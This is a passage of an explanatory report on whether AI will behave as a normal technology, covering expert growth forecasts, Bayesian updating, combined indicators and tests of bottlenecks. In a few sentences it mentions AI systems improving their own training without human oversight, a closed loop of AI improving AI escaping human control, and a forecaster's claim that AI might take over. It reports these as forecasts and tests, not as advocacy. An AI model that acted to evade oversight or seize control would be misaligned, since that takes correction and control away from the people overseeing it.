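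| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

They then forecast the US economy twice, once overall and once assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives median forecasts. Growth is the yearly average over 2025–2029 or 2045–2049. Labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth to 2030: overall / rapid | Growth to 2050: overall / rapid | Participation in 2030: overall / rapid | Participation in 2050: overall / rapid |
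|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth, even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion as the reason, but also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, some of those who forecast the highest growth expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these obstacles.

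These answers make the absence of fast growth weaker evidence. If AI progresses rapidly, the chance of growth averaging more than 10% in the late 2040s is only about 5% in the economists' pooled forecasts and about 10% in the AI experts'. Growth that fast would still be strong evidence. But if *p* is 5% instead of 50%, an observer who starts with an estimate of 50% and never sees such growth should lower that estimate only to 49%.

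### Disagreement about effects, not about pace

To measure where the economists' uncertainty came from, the study also divided the variance of their growth forecasts for 2030 (a measure of how widely the forecasts spread) into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
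| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

Economists disagree about the pace of AI progress, but that explains little of the spread in their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median growth forecast is 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Raising the rapid scenario's probability from 6.7% to 20%, and lowering the slow scenario's by the same amount, therefore adds less than 0.2 points to expected growth (0.133 × 1.3). The middle half of their overall forecasts spans a full point, from 2% to 3%.

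This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 analysis, which concluded that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". But the new result has weaknesses. Two economists who imagine very different versions of the rapid scenario would appear to disagree about its effects, when they really disagree about AI. Only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and its designers suspect that it missed people with the most extreme expectations. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward those rates.

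A comparison with another expert panel supports the finding. In February 2026, its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's participants had, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

Capability indicators may therefore only partly settle the economists' dispute. If a test proved that the rapid scenario had arrived, the median economist's growth forecast for 2030 would rise by only 0.8 points. Productivity statistics alone would take more than a decade to confirm a rise that small. Evidence about what happens after AI gains an ability would be more relevant. For example, researchers could record how many months pass between agents first doing a kind of work reliably and most firms in that field reorganizing around them.

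### Can either view be refuted?

Critics of each view complain that it can explain any outcome, and a view that fits every outcome equally well makes no predictions. After a slow year, people who expect AI to depart from normal technology can say that developers haven't fixed the tools yet, while those who expect it to remain normal can respond to a fast year by saying that AI hasn't reached the hard part.

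Explaining away a result is legitimate if the explanation leads to a testable prediction, but the explanation becomes an excuse if its supporters replace it after each failed prediction. Someone who blames poor tools for AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard should expect sharp improvement soon after better tools arrive. Someone who expects progress to stall should be able to name tasks that AI will still fail at in two years.

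Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they did try to make predictions that would test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. But their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives no probabilities for them, so nobody can calculate how much a success or failure should shift the odds. In September, Narayanan made a riskier prediction, that even automating 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs wouldn't cause a discontinuity. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. A sudden jump in output soon after AI took over the tasks would be strong evidence against his prediction. He makes an exception for a fully closed loop of AI improving AI, which he thinks could break the balance between AI and human control.

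Some forecasters on the other side have also made claims that events could soon contradict. After METR confirmed a speed-up at Anthropic in November 2026, Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon and said AI might take over within six to 12 months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). If nothing dramatic happened by the end of 2027, that would count against his prediction of rapid progress, though it wouldn't refute his claim that AI might take over.

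Honest observers can disagree more as evidence arrives. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that each side in the debate over how fast AI diffuses seems to grow more certain as more data come out. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose two people start at 50% and read the same three reports. One thinks each report is twice as probable under a discontinuous transition as under normal technology dynamics, and the other thinks it is half as probable. If both update correctly, they finish at 89% and 11%.

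The same observations also fit both futures because the two sides care about different evidence. Scott Alexander thinks the dispute depends on recursive self-improvement, which matters much less to Narayanan and Kapoor. The two sides could learn from the same report only if they stated their probabilities before it came out.

### Combining indicators

Several weak indicators can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. If five such indicators are each 1.5 times as probable under a discontinuous transition as under normal technology dynamics, observing all five multiplies the odds of a discontinuous transition by 7.6, which raises a 50% probability to 88%. If a single cause produced all five, they count as one indicator, and the probability rises only to 60%.

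Sarma and colleagues recommend combining time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. The combination is useful for measuring the pace of AI progress because these signals have different errors. But none of them measures AI's effect on the economy, which is what economists disagree about most. A better set would include at least one measure from each stage, such as a capability score, the time firms take to respond to a new ability, and output in the industries that have responded.

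*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes two tests, and finds signals of both continuity and discontinuity so far. Under the first, AI is normal as long as simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. This test would wrongly count the future in *AI 2027* as normal, because progress there accelerates along a smooth and possibly predictable curve. The second test is whether systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. This is closer to the real dispute, but clear evidence might arrive only after the transition had begun.

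### Testing the bottlenecks directly

Researchers could also test the assumptions each side uses to explain away evidence. Toner and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, and simple experiments could examine most of them.

| Proposed bottleneck | Possible test | Result that favors fast progress | Result that favors slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tools | Keep the model the same and improve only its software | Most of the gap to human performance closes | The gap stays about as large |
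| Tasks that are hard to specify or grade | Choose a random sample of research tasks now and record when AI masters each | The later tasks fall as quickly as the early ones | Progress stalls once the easy tasks are gone |
| Work between tasks | Measure human hours per finished project | Hours fall toward zero | Hours level off, even when AI does every listed task |
| Computing power | Give some research teams half the usual chips but the same AI agents | Output falls only slightly | Output falls by close to half |

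OpenAI has already run something like the test of tools. With OpenAI's own software, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, far above its score with the standard software. The fast side's explanation was right in that case, though tools may matter differently in games with fixed rules than in office work.

The test of computing power would measure how much output depends on chips. If labor and chips matter equally, as in Cotra's square-root model, halving the chips should cut output by about 29%. A much smaller loss would mean that AI researchers can work around a chip shortage.

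Researchers would have to repeat these tests with each generation of models, because a bottleneck can disappear at one level of ability and return at the next. But they could get results within months.

### Does skill at AI research transfer?

An AI that could do all AI research might still be poor at running a factory or developing a drug. Some workshop participants thought such a system would obviously succeed at many other tasks. Others expected developers to need costly data from each new field. AI companies have plenty of data about their own research but much less about other industries.

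Toner and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to two properties that researchers could measure. One is sample efficiency, or how little data a system needs to learn a new task. Suppose one generation of models needs 10,000 worked examples to handle insurance claims as well as a professional, the next needs 1,000, and the one after that needs 100. This would suggest that skill was becoming easier to transfer. If the number stayed at 10,000 while AI research sped up, the models would be getting better at research without needing fewer examples to learn other work.

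Serial experimentation is the need to finish one experiment before designing the next. The minimum time for a project is then:

time = number of rounds × time per round

If developing a new material takes eight rounds of experiments at three months each, the project takes two years. A smarter AI might choose better experiments and need only four rounds, which would cut the time to one year. An automated laboratory that finished each round in a week could do all eight in two months. Toner and colleagues note that such laboratories are starting to appear in materials science, and that developers already train many robots in simulation. Nobody knows how far either method will work in other fields.

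Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, how useful training in simulation is in the real world, and how well automated data collection works. If the gains from automated research at AI companies were slow to transfer to other fields, governments would have time to respond before large effects appeared there. Fast transfer would remove much of that time.
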